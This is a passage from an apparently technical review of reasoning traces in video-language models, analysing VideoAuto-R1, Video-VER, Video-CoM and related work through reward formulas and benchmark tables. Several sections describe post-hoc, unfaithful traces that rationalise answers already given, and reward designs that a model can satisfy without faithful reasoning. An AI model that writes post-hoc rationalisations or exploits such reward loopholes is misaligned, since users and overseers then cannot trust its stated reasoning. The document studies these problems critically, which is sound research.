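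Even if both modes gave the same answer to every question, the answer could still depend on the trace when there is one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five text models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history, the models averaged 78.4% without reasoning and 79.6% with it, so they hardly needed to reason. But when the researchers took questions a model had answered correctly and replaced its trace with a misleading one, more than half of the answers flipped in every model.

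### How VideoAuto-R1 answers twice

Liu and colleagues concluded that a video model should reason only when necessary. Their model, VideoAuto-R1, learns to write an answer, then a trace, then a final answer. The prompt instructs it to repeat the first answer at the end unless that answer needs correcting. If the model can't answer without reasoning, it should replace the first answer with a fixed fallback string, "Let's analyze the problem step by step".

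Training used GRPO on 83,000 text, image and video questions, with no SFT. Both answers earn a reward:

$$R = 0.9\,R_1 + 1.1\,R_2 + R_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{fallback}}$$

*R*₁ and *R*₂ are the accuracy rewards for the two answers. The fallback reward is 1 if the model defers and its final answer is right. Leaving out the format reward, a question with a single correct answer can earn:

| First answer | Final answer | Reward |
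|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2.0 |
| Fallback string | Right | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 |
| Wrong, or fallback string | Wrong | 0 |

With the uneven weights, the model gets a higher reward for correcting a wrong first answer than for spoiling a right one, whereas equal weights would reward both the same. No part of the reward depends on the trace, so once the first answer is right, the model gets the full reward by repeating it, whatever it writes in between.

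The fallback bonus is meant to discourage guessing, but it does so only on some questions. Let *p* be the chance that a first guess is right and *q* the chance that the final answer is right. On top of the reward for the final answer, guessing earns an average of 0.9*p* and deferring earns 0.3*q*. If the guess doesn't influence the final answer, guessing earns more whenever *p* is more than a third of *q*. With four options, a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so deferring earns more only if *q* is above 75%. With ten options, as in one VideoMMMU question shown in the paper, that threshold falls to 30%. The bonus therefore suits mathematics and questions with many options. Without the bonus, accuracy was 2.2 points lower on VideoMMMU and 1.3 points lower on VideoMME.

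After training, a confidence check decides whether the model reasons. It computes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its first answer. If the mean is at least 0.97, generation stops and the first answer is final. Otherwise, the model goes on to reason. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.96 has a mean of about 0.975 and passes, while one with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 has a mean of about 0.944 and leads to reasoning. The model always reasons if its first answer is the fallback string.

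The threshold controls how often the model reasons. Raising it from 0.86 to 0.98 increased the share of VideoMMMU questions with reasoning from 29% to 55%, and accuracy from 57.5% to 58.7%. On VideoMME, the model also reasoned more often, but accuracy stayed about the same.

### Where the accuracy came from

Because VideoAuto-R1 gives two answers, its developers could score each of them. They report the best result from three limits on the number of frames, which flatters all the scores slightly:

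| Benchmark | Base model, direct (%) | First answer (%) | Final answer, always reasoning (%) | Questions with reasoning under the confidence check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 66.0 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 40 |
| MVBench | 67.1 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 25 |
| MMVU | 66.2 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 39 |
| VideoMMMU | 54.7 | 54.6 | 58.7 | 51 |
| MVP | 36.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 | 44 |

MVBench contains short questions about actions and changes, and MMVU contains expert questions from several disciplines. MVP pairs similar videos that have opposite answers, and a model must get both right. Another table in the paper gives the share of MMVU questions with reasoning as 28%.

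On VideoMME and MVBench, nearly all the improvement from training over the base model appears in the first answer, and the reasoning trace adds nothing to the average score. On VideoMMMU, the first answer is no better than the base model's, and the whole gain of about 4 points comes after the trace.

This division can vary with how the model is trained. Liu and colleagues also trained a version to decide when to reason, using questions labelled by whether direct answering or reasoning had worked better. Forcing that version to reason lowered its accuracy on VideoMMMU from 55.4% to 54.8%, but raised it on MMVU and MVP by nearly 3 points each. When allowed to choose, it reasoned on only 1% of VideoMME questions.

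VideoAuto-R1 averages 44 tokens per response, compared with 149 for a separate model trained with ordinary GRPO to reason before its only answer. VideoAuto-R1 averages 91 tokens when it always reasons, so the confidence check itself cuts response length by about half.

That separate model has a counterpart trained with GRPO on direct answers alone. The reasoning model scored 66.1% on VideoMME and 56.4% on VideoMMMU, compared with 66.0% and 54.4% for the direct-answer model. But a simple SFT model trained only to output answers scored 56.5% on VideoMMMU, so a gain of this size doesn't require reasoning even on that benchmark.

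*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compares training with and without reasoning across a range of tasks, and measures the causal importance and verifiability of the reasoning traces. On tasks where the traces scored low on both measures, accuracy differed by about 5 points between the two kinds of training. Where either score was high, training with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. By analogy, the tiny gap on VideoMME is a reason to suspect that the traces there have little influence, though a test of causal dependence would be needed to confirm it.

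### What a trace written after an answer can explain

VideoAuto-R1 generates its first answer before its trace, so the trace can't have caused that answer. The trace may still describe the grounds for the answer accurately, but nothing in the training ensures this. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for unfaithful reasoning, uses the term post-hoc reasoning for steps that a model constructs to rationalize an answer it has already settled on. When the confidence check stops generation early, the user gets no trace, so the model's most confident answers come without an explanation.

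Unlike the first answer, the final answer can depend on the trace, because the model generates it after the trace. This is clearest when the answer changes. One VideoMMMU question gives a uniform distribution from 1.5 to 4.5 and asks for the probability that a value is below 3.5, given that it is below 4. VideoAuto-R1 first answered 0.75, with a confidence of 0.92. Its trace then divides 2/3 by 2.5/3 to get 0.8, and the model corrects its answer. Every step is right, and the new answer follows from them. The calculation probably contributed to the change, although a strict test would replace it with filler text of the same length and check whether the model still corrects its answer.

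If the answer stays the same after reasoning, the trace may have confirmed it or had no effect on it. Another question describes a team member who has many ideas but neglects practical details, and asks for that person's role in a well-known model of teamwork. VideoAuto-R1 correctly answered "Plant", then reasoned because its confidence was only 0.94. The trace restates the description, matches it to the wording of the option and repeats the answer, so a reader can't tell whether the model would have detected a mistake.

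The evidence that the trace has no effect on the result is much stronger for locating events. On ActivityNet and NExT-GQA, two benchmarks that ask for time spans, the first and final answers score the same on every measure to one decimal place. The model almost certainly repeats its first span. In one example, it is asked when rafters pull a man back onto their raft. It answers 42.5 to 58.3 seconds, but the event takes place from 70 to 73 seconds. In the trace, the model nevertheless describes the rescue as if it had observed it in the wrong span, with a man in the river at 42.5 seconds and the rafters working together to pull him in.

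Liu and colleagues suggest that locating an event needs little deduction and that the model never had SFT to teach it to reason about time spans. The reward may also contribute, since repeating a good first span is a safe way to collect the second reward. Liu and colleagues chose to skip reasoning on these tasks by default.

A model can settle on its answer before it writes the trace, even if the answer appears after the trace. Cox and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their text models just before the trace began. On most tasks, the classifiers predicted the final answer with scores above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. When the experimenters pushed the internal activity towards the opposite answer, the models sometimes invented a premise to support it, such as that the footballer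 Lionel Messi plays basketball. VideoAuto-R1 gives a first answer before the trace, so an early commitment that may be hidden in other models is visible. Researchers could run a similar experiment on video by replacing this first answer with a wrong one and checking whether the trace supports it.

### Shorter traces without examples to imitate

When reasoning adds little, a model can skip the trace or keep it short. In *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Videos*, Zhong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared three modes: answering directly, giving a brief justification and then an answer ("concise reasoning"), and writing a long trace in the style of Video-R1, with its "Hmm" and "Wait". In their timings, long traces took about 25 times as long as direct answers and 7 times as long as concise reasoning.

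They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on the same pool of 260,000 questions that Video-R1 used. They used only the usual answer and format rewards and no SFT, so the model developed its own concise style. The table shows four of their nine benchmarks and the average of all nine, with 16 frames per video:

| Model | Mode | VideoMME | MLVU | EgoSchema | Video-Holmes | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
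| Base | Direct | 55.5 | 55.4 | 52.5 | 35.7 | 49.7 |
| Base | Concise | 52.8 | 47.3 | 53.3 | 32.1 | 45.2 |
| GRPO | Direct | 56.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 38.6 | 51.8 |
| GRPO | Concise | 55.4 | 58.4 | 53.1 | 40.0 | 52.0 |
| Video-R1 | Long trace | 54.9 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 39.4 | 50.9 |

Asking the base model for concise reasoning lowered its score by 4.5 points on average. GRPO raised its score with concise reasoning by 6.7 points, so about two-thirds of that gain made up for the loss. After training, direct answering and concise reasoning scored nearly the same overall, although concise reasoning was ahead on six benchmarks and behind on three.

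The concise model beat Video-R1 on seven of the nine tests. More than half of its 1.1-point average lead comes from EgoSchema, a test on long first-person videos, where Video-R1 does unusually badly. These results suggest no accuracy advantage from long traces and SFT. The comparison can't isolate the effect of trace length, because Video-R1 also had the SFT stage and extra rewards, including one for longer responses. Zhong and colleagues also didn't score the steps, so a shorter trace might be more accurate or might just contain fewer claims to get wrong.

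Their final model scores much higher, with 60.6% on VideoMME, but it also processes 96 frames of each video instead of 16. It makes room for them by merging similar visual tokens and discarding unimportant ones. Giving the GRPO model these compressed frames only at test time had already raised its score from 55.4% to 59.5%, so most of the improvement came from the extra frames.

One of the paper's sample questions shows how this can distort a comparison of traces. The question asks for the estimated value of the global marketing industry, which appears in a single frame as $475 billion. Video-R1's sparse frames did not include it. In a 668-word trace, Video-R1 reports finding no such figure, compares the options for plausibility and chooses $612 billion. The concise model reads out the right number. Its trace is better grounded because it had the evidence, and Video-R1's statement that the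 figure was missing was true of the frames it received.

### Why scores don't transfer between papers

Differences in frames and other settings also make it unsafe to set one paper's scores beside another's. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaVid-R1*, tested the base model and Video-R1 too, which gives three versions of the same comparison on VideoMME:

| Paper | Maximum frames | Base model, direct (%) | Video-R1, reasoning (%) | Difference |
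|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | 16 | 50.3 | 53.3 | +3.0 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 | 55.5 | 54.9 | −0.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | 256 | 66.0 | 64.3 | −1.7 |

Video-R1 beats or loses to its base model depending on who runs the test. Two of the papers use the same number of frames, yet their scores for the unchanged base model differ by 5 points, so comparing the concise model's 55.4% with VideoAuto-R1's 67.3% would be meaningless.

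Kulkarni and Fazli re-tested VideoAuto-R1 on VideoMMMU with a limit of 32 frames and found a smaller gain than its developers had reported. It scored 54.2%, 2.1 points above the base model. The developers had reported 58.6%, a lead of 3.9 points, after choosing the best of several frame limits for both models.

### Imitating long traces before reinforcement learning

VersaVid-R1, later renamed VidBridge-R1, also starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and is trained directly with GRPO. Its 10,800 training samples include two unusual tasks. In one, a black screen hides an event and the model has to work out what happened. In the other, the video alternates between two unrelated clips and the question concerns only one of them.

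In an appendix, Chen, Zhang and colleagues test whether SFT on long traces would have helped. They prepared 18,309 samples, trained the base model to imitate them and then applied the same reinforcement learning:

| Training | VideoMME | LongVideoBench | MVBench | NExT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answers | 50.3 | 41.8 | 61.1 | 75.7 |
| SFT on answers only | 52.6 | 49.4 | 61.7 | 77.0 |
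| SFT on traces | 49.4 | 43.7 | 57.1 | 70.5 |
| SFT on traces, then GRPO | 50.2 | 46.4 | 56.8 | 77.0 |
| GRPO only | 55.1 | 54.7 | 62.9 | 80.4 |

Reinforcement learning did not make up for the poor start. Liu and colleagues saw the same problem with Video-R1's traces. Their model scored 61.7% on VideoMME after SFT and GRPO, compared with 66.1% after GRPO alone.

VersaVid-R1 also reports that the model trained with SFT invented more than the GRPO-only model. One SFT trace describes an hour-long black screen in a video shorter than three minutes. Another describes various ingredients in a pot that holds only chicken and water, then answers that the chicken is cooking with some unspecified food. The GRPO-only model answers both questions correctly. But the paper bases this finding on selected example traces and does not count false claims. The GRPO-only trace about the chicken is also just one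 sentence, which identifies the other ingredient as water, so it had little room to invent anything else. A fair comparison would measure false claims as a share of all claims.

The developers think the model was imitating reasoning beyond its ability. The way they produced the traces suggests another possible cause. More than half of the samples were captioning tasks, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the traces with access to the video. For the question-answering tasks, a vision model first described each video, and QwQ, a text-only reasoning model, then wrote the long trace from that description without seeing the video. Another text model corrected mistakes and changed phrases such as "video caption" to "video". The trained model seems to have learned to write as if it were reading a caption, since its trace about the pot includes the phrase "it mentions that the main ingredient is chicken".

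If this is right, the problem lies more in these particular traces than in SFT itself. Video-R2's traces came from Gemini, which was given the videos, and SFT on them made the model more accurate and far more consistent than the prompted base model. Nobody has yet trained one model on two sets of traces for the same videos, one written by a model given the videos and one by a model given only text about them, and counted the false steps in each.

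## Reasoning that departs from what the video shows: the visual evidence reward

The model that reported extra ingredients in a pot of chicken and water invented a detail, then reasoned sensibly from it. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Drifts*, call this visual thinking drift. They compared models with and without reasoning on ten benchmarks, proposed an explanation for why reasoning reduced accuracy, and trained a model, Video-VER, with a reward for citing visual evidence.

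The detail that misleads the model can be invented or out of date. In one of their examples, a model answers correctly when asked directly, but when it reasons first, it assumes some water is hot and reaches a wrong answer. In another, it relies on earlier frames and ignores the most recent ones. A drifting trace for the cooking clip might be: "The pan is boiling over, so the cook has to act quickly. The next action is turning off the heat. Answer: D." The conclusion follows from the first sentence, but the clip doesn't show anything boiling over.

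Luo and colleagues also apply the term to traces in which the model reasons its way out of a correct first impression. Asked whether a video shows a complete motorcycle, Video-R1 describes one in a garage, clearly visible and well lit. It then concludes that the motorcycle isn't complete because it may not be ready for use. Citing more visual evidence might not help here, since the error is in the inference rather than the perception.

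### Ten benchmarks with and without reasoning

The comparison covers the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, as well as Video-R1. For reasoning, all three received Video-R1's prompt. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, with at most 16 frames per video. Of the benchmarks new here, VideoHallucer and EventHallusion test whether models report things that aren't in the video, and TempCompass, TVBench and Vinoground test their grasp of time and order. Each cell gives the score for direct answering, then the score with reasoning:

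| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 62.8 → 57.4 | 63.6 → 59.8 | 62.9 → 65.1 |
| VideoMME | 55.9 → 53.2 | 59.2 → 54.7 | 68.7 → 67.0 |
| VideoMMMU | 41.7 → 33.8 | 47.3 → 47.8 | 56.7 → 65.0 |
| MMVU | 59.5 → 53.6 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 75.5 → 78.9 |
| VideoHallucer | 44.8 → 40.4 | 51.8 → 44.1 | 61.8 → 63.4 |
| EventHallusion | 54.9 → 49.9 | 64.5 → 67.3 | 83.9 → 83.6 |
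| VSI-Bench | 30.1 → 25.4 | 32.3 → 31.4 | 27.8 → 45.3 |
| TempCompass | 67.3 → 59.8 | 73.7 → 71.3 | 77.8 → 79.3 |
| TVBench | 45.2 → 47.2 | 52.2 → 49.9 | 55.1 → 60.9 |
| Vinoground (group score) | 6.0 → 5.8 | 14.8 → 12.8 | 23.8 → 23.6 |

Reasoning lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score on nine of the ten benchmarks, and by an average of 4.2 points across all ten. The 7-billion-parameter model scored lower on eight, with an average drop of 2.4 points. An unfamiliar prompt could explain some of this, since neither model had been trained in that style of reasoning. But Video-R1, which had been trained on the same prompt, also scored lower with reasoning on most of the benchmarks, much as it did in the later VideoAuto-R1 comparison.

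With reasoning, GPT-4o improved on seven benchmarks and by 3.8 points on average, with nearly half of the total gain coming from VSI-Bench. The loss from reasoning is therefore a finding about small open models, since it didn't hold even for a proprietary model from 2024.

Results also varied across the 20 subtasks of MVBench. Reasoning improved counting, for example, but worsened recognition of scene transitions. This seems reasonable, because writing down a running tally may help a model count events, whereas recognizing a change of scene takes little reasoning.

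### How errors could accumulate

A model generates each step from the video, the question and everything it has written so far. With *v* for the video, *q* for the question, *c* for the steps and *a* for the answer, the probability of a whole response is

$$p(c_{1:T}, a \mid q, v) = \left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_t \mid c_{<t}, q, v)\right] p(a \mid c_{1:T}, q, v)$$

Every term includes the video and a growing amount of the model's own text. Luo and colleagues argue that this text gradually outweighs the video, so that later steps depend more on what usually follows such sentences than on the frames. For example, once the model has written that a pan is boiling over, it is likely to write next that the cook turns off the heat, whatever the cook is doing in the video.

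The other part of their argument is that errors compound. If each step has a probability *ε* of introducing a false detail, the chance that all *T* steps are free of error is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T \approx 1 - T\varepsilon$$

With a 3% risk per step and ten steps, the exact value is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%. The approximation gives 70%, which is a little too low because it counts a trace with two errors twice.

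This calculation treats the steps as independent, but drift implies that they aren't. If 3% of the steps are false, a hundred traces of ten steps each contain 30 false steps. These would affect about 26 traces if the errors were independent, but only three if one invention led to the next until all ten steps in a trace were false.

The formula holds even if errors aren't independent, as long as *ε* is the risk of a first error in a trace that has none so far. But that risk must still be constant, and it would probably rise if the video lost influence along the way. If it climbed steadily from 1% at the first step to 10% at the tenth, 57% of traces would be free of error. Finding out how the risk actually changes would require counting false steps by their position in the trace.

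False steps also don't always change the answer. The kettle in the cooking trace and the misplaced cat in VCR-Bench made no difference to theirs. If one in five of the 26 flawed traces turned a right answer into a wrong one, accuracy would fall by about 5 points, but reasoning might correct as many answers elsewhere, so the formula can't predict by itself whether reasoning will help or hurt. It also fits the MVBench subtasks poorly, since counting probably takes more perception steps than recognizing a scene transition.

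Luo and colleagues also sampled 20 reasoned responses to each question and took the most common answer. This majority vote raised accuracy for every model in most cases. They take this as a sign that traces are unstable and that a single one can easily go wrong. If 12 of the 20 traces reach the right answer, the vote is right, while a single trace would be wrong 40% of the time. But if 12 traces make the same mistake, perhaps because the decisive frame is missing, the vote is wrong. The improvement therefore suggests that many errors vary between attempts, but it doesn't show that they come from the video losing influence.

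### Measuring attention to the video

Luo and colleagues make a theoretical case that the model's text outweighs the video, but other researchers have measured models' attention. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL 128 frames from each video in a VideoMME sample. They identified the frame that received the most attention when the model gave its answer, and found that attention to this frame fell steadily as the trace grew. Studies of still images report the same trend. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that attention to the image eventually becomes negligible. In *Don't Blink* (2026), attention to the part of the image that holds the evidence fell by 53% to 91% in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

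A fall of this kind is partly arithmetic, because attention weights sum to one and each new token takes a share from the rest. If a thousand visual tokens and a hundred text tokens all received equal attention, the video would get 91% of it. After another thousand tokens of reasoning, the video would get 48%, even though every token still received equal attention.

Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, avoid this problem by measuring what share of the attention on the image goes to the evidence. They studied Qwen3.5-4B, used here as an image model, and focused on a few attention heads (small units that each distribute attention in their own way) that pick out the relevant part of a picture. Disabling four of these heads lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than disabling four random ones. Over a trace, the share of these heads' visual attention that went to the evidence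 fell by about a quarter, so they do lose focus, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

Less attention late in a trace can also be harmless. When the model was stating a visual fact, the heads attended much more to the evidence than to an equally large piece of background. At the final answer, they attended to both equally. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the answer follows from facts the model has already written down. If the model has written "wooden spoon", for example, it can conclude "stirring" without looking again. This becomes a problem when a written fact is wrong and the model doesn't check it.

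*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tests this more directly by swapping the image partway through the reasoning and checking whether the model detects the change. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, a far larger model than the others here, detected the swap 88.8% of the time when none of its earlier reasoning was kept, but only 34.1% of the time when all of it was. When the question came in a new turn of the conversation, the rate recovered to 85.4% with the full reasoning kept. This is the best evidence that models rely on their earlier text at the expense of the image, though they can still use the image if something prompts them to.

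Attempts to restore attention have had modest effects. Showing the image again at intervals raised accuracy by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*. For video, Sun and colleagues repeated the four most helpful frames and raised accuracy from 62.7% to 65.0% on 300 questions, a gain of seven answers. But they used the answer key to choose those frames, by checking which ones made the correct answer more likely. They did this check without any reasoning, so repeating a frame can help even when there is no trace to distract the model. Wang and colleagues found no benefit from increasing total attention to the image, but training the attention heads to focus on the evidence added 1.8 points over otherwise identical training, so where a model looks seems to matter more than how much.

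### How the visual evidence reward works

Luo and colleagues' own remedy leaves attention alone and changes the reward:

1. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-72B receives each video, the question and the correct answer, and writes a short description of the visual details that support the answer.
2. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model generates eight responses to the question.
3. A text-only judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, compares each trace with the description. It returns 1 if the reasoning uses facts from the description and 0 if it doesn't.
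4. A response with a judge score of 1 and a correct answer earns an extra 0.3, on top of the usual rewards for accuracy, format and length.

The larger model gets the answer in advance because finding support for a known answer is easier than solving the question. Luo and colleagues argue that this keeps the descriptions relevant and makes invention less likely. But a description can't confirm an event that happens after the video ends. In one example, the question is which object a person will take next, and the answer is the shoe. According to the description, the person removes both shoes, and the next step would be to put them away "or put on ...". This is a guess made to fit the answer, and a trace can earn the bonus by agreeing with it.

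Giving the bonus only for correct answers prevents training from reinforcing wrong ones. If all four responses in a group were wrong but two described the video well, an unconditional bonus would produce rewards of 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0, and advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token of the first two responses would become more likely, including the wrong answer. However, the condition also means that a model that observes everything correctly but makes one bad inference gets no reward for its observations.

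The bonus has the most influence on easy questions. If two responses are wrong and two are right, and only one of the right ones cites the evidence, the rewards are 1.3, 1, 0 and 0. The advantages are about +1.24, +0.73, −0.98 and −0.98, so training still strongly reinforces the correct answer that cites no evidence. If all four are right, the bonus alone determines which traces become more common, much as with the GRPO-CARE bonus.

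### What a judge that reads text can miss

According to the project page, the judge scores each intermediate thought and checks whether its claims "can actually be verified against the video". Under the published prompt, however, the judge gives one score for the whole trace, has no access to the video, and only has to decide whether the reasoning uses facts from the description. Like VCR-Bench's judge, it would not penalize the invented kettle.

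One printed training example has a similar flaw. The question is what a person relies on while descending a cliff, and the answer is a rope. The description mentions both the rope and a harness. The model's trace cites the rope but also states there is no sign of a harness. Under the judge's instructions, this trace should earn the bonus even though it contradicts the description the judge is reading.

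In the same example, the correct answer can count as evidence because the description repeats it. A trace that reaches "rope" for any reason therefore already shares a fact with the description. On such questions, the bonus adds little to the accuracy reward. Luo and colleagues argue that the simple yes-or-no score limits the damage from errors in the descriptions, since a response loses only its bonus when a match is missed. This is sensible, but the reward then tests only whether a trace contains something true and relevant.

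The length reward also works against the stated aim. It favours the same range of lengths as Video-R1's bonus, even though longer traces should drift more according to Luo and colleagues.

### A gain of 4.0 points over which baseline

Video-VER starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It went through SFT on Video-R1's traces and then 2,000 steps of GRPO with the new reward. The table gives its scores with reasoning and its lead over three alternatives:

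| Benchmark | Video-VER | Lead over base, reasoning | Lead over base, direct | Lead over Video-R1, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 64.1 | +4.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| VideoMME | 59.3 | +4.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| VideoMMMU | 52.7 | +4.9 | +5.4 | +0.4 |
| MMVU | 65.1 | +4.6 | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| VideoHallucer | 53.1 | +9.0 | +1.3 | +8.9 |
| EventHallusion | 70.0 | +2.7 | +5.5 | +18.6 |
| VSI-Bench | 34.6 | +3.2 | +2.3 | −1.2 |
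| TempCompass | 74.0 | +2.7 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| TVBench | 52.8 | +2.9 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Vinoground (group score) | 14.4 | +1.6 | −0.4 | +5.0 |
| Average | 54.0 | +4.0 | +1.7 | +3.4 |

Video-VER's headline gains, 4.0 points on average and 9.0 at most, are over the base model when both reason. About three-fifths of the average gain only recovers what the base model lost by reasoning. Compared with the base model answering directly, Video-VER leads by an average of 1.7 points, and two-thirds of that lead comes from two benchmarks, VideoMMMU and EventHallusion. Luo and colleagues rank Video-VER first among open models on nine of the ten benchmarks. In the printed scores, it is first outright on seven, ties with Video-R1 on VideoMME, and is slightly behind the base model answering directly on Vinoground's group score.

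The comparison with Video-R1 is closer to a test of the reward, because the two models share a base, the SFT traces and much of the training data. Video-VER leads by an average of about 0.3 points on the six benchmarks where Luo and colleagues copied Video-R1's published scores, and by 8.2 on the four they ran themselves. The two largest gaps are on hallucination tests, so the reward may well help most there. But most of the gap on EventHallusion reflects how badly Video-R1 did, since its 51.4% is 13 points below its own base model answering directly.

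Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward. Isolating it would require a second model with the same SFT, data and training steps but no evidence bonus, and the published ablations don't include one. One ablation replaces the question-specific descriptions with general captions of the video. This lowered scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, but only by 0.4 points on average, so tailoring the evidence to the question contributed little to the 4.0-point gain. The other ablation varies the number of frames at test time. Going from 16 to 32 frames raised the average score from 52.5 to 54.0, a gain nearly as large as Video-VER's lead over direct answering.

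### Whether the traces improved

Luo and colleagues measured answer accuracy on all ten benchmarks and showed selected examples of the traces. They didn't score the traces of Video-VER and the other models on a common scale. Even the two hallucination benchmarks score only the answers.

In the examples, Video-VER's traces are more descriptive. One question asks how many buttons a person fastens. Video-R1 counts them one by one and wrongly answers five. Video-VER describes a maroon blouse with a V-neckline, a curtain and a plastic bag on the table, then correctly answers four without counting the buttons. VAS, the Video-R2 score for how visual a trace sounds, would probably be higher for this trace, but none of the details about the room support the answer.

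Even the printed failure case is hard to interpret. When asked how many chairs are in a room, Video-VER first gives a total of four, spread between the dining table and the staircase. A few sentences later, it gives a total of six, with four at the table and two elsewhere. Luo and colleagues attribute the failure to frames missing from the sample, which could explain a wrong count but not why the trace contains two different counts.

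*EG-VQA* (2026) tests reinforcement learning without an evidence reward, a control that the Video-VER study lacks. The benchmark scores the evidence a model cites, including its timing, separately from the answer. Without the reward, training raised answer accuracy from 28.0% to 36.2% on the more lenient of two measures but barely improved the evidence. With the reward, accuracy reached 42.7%, and the two evidence scores rose from 15.8 and 4.2 to 37.9 and 12.3.

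The result depended on how finely the reward graded the evidence. Without the reward's continuous part, which gives partial credit for evidence that is close in time and meaning, the evidence scores were 15.3 and 3.6, slightly lower than with no evidence reward, but accuracy was still 1.8 points higher. Video-VER's yes-or-no reward is also coarse and doesn't account for timing, so its higher accuracy could have come with little or no improvement in the evidence it cites.

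## Rewarding intermediate steps: Video-CoM and VideoP2R

Video-VER's evidence reward gives a whole trace a single yes-or-no score. Two models from November 2025 are trained with finer scores. Video-CoM is rewarded for correct actions on the video, such as zooming in on the right part of a frame. VideoP2R describes the video in one part of its trace and reasons in another, and each part has its own reward. Both models start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and they answered more accurately with the step reward than without it.

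More accurate answers don't prove that the steps improved. A higher score on the rewarded measure is better evidence, but training directly optimizes that score. The evidence would be most convincing if the model trained with a step reward produced better steps than one trained the same way without it, judged by a measure that training didn't use.

### Steps as actions

Most video reasoning models receive their frames once and then reason in text. Rasheed, Zumri and colleagues (2025), in *Video-CoM*, let the model ask for more. It starts with up to 32 frames, each labelled with a frame number and the number of the segment it comes from. It can then take three kinds of action over at most five turns:

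- *Find-segment*: the model names a segment and receives up to eight more frames from it.
- *Find-frame*: the model names a frame and receives it at high resolution.
- *Spatial-zoom*: the model draws a box on a frame and receives an enlarged view of that region.

In one question about a swimming race, the model has to find the time difference shown for Williams, the English swimmer, in a graphic that appears at the 50-metre turn. The reference solution selects segment 3, where the swimmers turn, then frame 963, where the graphic lists three names. It then zooms in on the third line, which shows "+0.34".

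Training begins with SFT, which includes 15,000 questions of this kind, and continues with GRPO on another 3,000. Rasheed and colleagues call their version of the second stage reasoning-aware GRPO. It adds the share of correct actions to the usual accuracy reward:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

Here *N* is the number of actions the model took, and *c* is 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. A segment or frame is correct if the annotations list it as showing the evidence. A box is correct if its overlap with the annotated box is at least 0.3 of the total area the two cover.

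Suppose that, on the swimming question, the model selects segment 3 and frame 963 but draws its box around all three lines of the graphic. If the lines are equally tall, the box is three times as large as it should be and the overlap is 0.33, which is just enough to count as correct. All three actions are therefore correct, and the step reward is 1. The model then misreads the time and answers "+0.18". Its total reward is 0 + 1 = 1, the same as for a response that gets every action wrong and guesses the right answer.

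The effect on training depends on the rest of the group. The real groups contain eight responses, but four are enough to illustrate it:

| Answer | Correct actions | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage with the accuracy reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 of 3 | 2 | +1.54 | +1 |
| Wrong (misread the time) | 3 of 3 | 1 | −0.14 | −1 |
| Right (guessed) | 0 of 3 | 1 | −0.14 | +1 |
| Wrong | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −1.26 | −1 |

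The accuracy reward alone would reinforce the lucky guess as strongly as the response that found the evidence. The step reward removes the reinforcement for the lucky guess and nearly removes the penalty for the response whose only error was in reading the number.

Each trajectory still gets only one total reward, so in the last row the correct action has the same advantage of −1.26 as the two wrong ones. The printed formula also averages over the actions the model took, so one correct find-segment gets the same reward as a correct sequence of three. Like the precision score in VCR-Bench, it doesn't penalize omissions. The sentences the model writes between actions are neither rewarded nor penalized, so the model could zoom in on the right line and still describe a swimmer who isn't there.

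### What the action reward changed

Rasheed and colleagues compared three stages of training on Video-CoM-Bench, their own set of 1,000 questions with human-checked annotations. They counted a trajectory's actions as adequate if more than 30% were correct, so one correct action out of three is enough. The last column combines the two measures:

| Training | Right answers (%) | Adequate actions (%) | Both (%) |
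|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 64.0 | 49.2 | 38.1 |
| SFT + GRPO, accuracy reward only | 66.7 | 51.0 | 37.6 |
| SFT + GRPO, accuracy and step rewards | 68.7 | 53.8 | 39.2 |

With the accuracy reward alone, correct answers rose by 2.7 points, but correct answers with adequate actions fell by 0.5. The net gain therefore came entirely from answers the model reached without adequate evidence, much like the extra correct answers that contradicted their traces in the Video-R2 experiments.

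Adding the step reward raised accuracy by another 2.0 points, 1.6 of them from answers with adequate actions. About 57% of right answers then came with adequate actions, up from 56% after ordinary GRPO but still below the SFT model's 60%. The differences are also small. If 10% of the questions changed between right and wrong between two models, the 95% margin on a difference in accuracy would be about 2 points.

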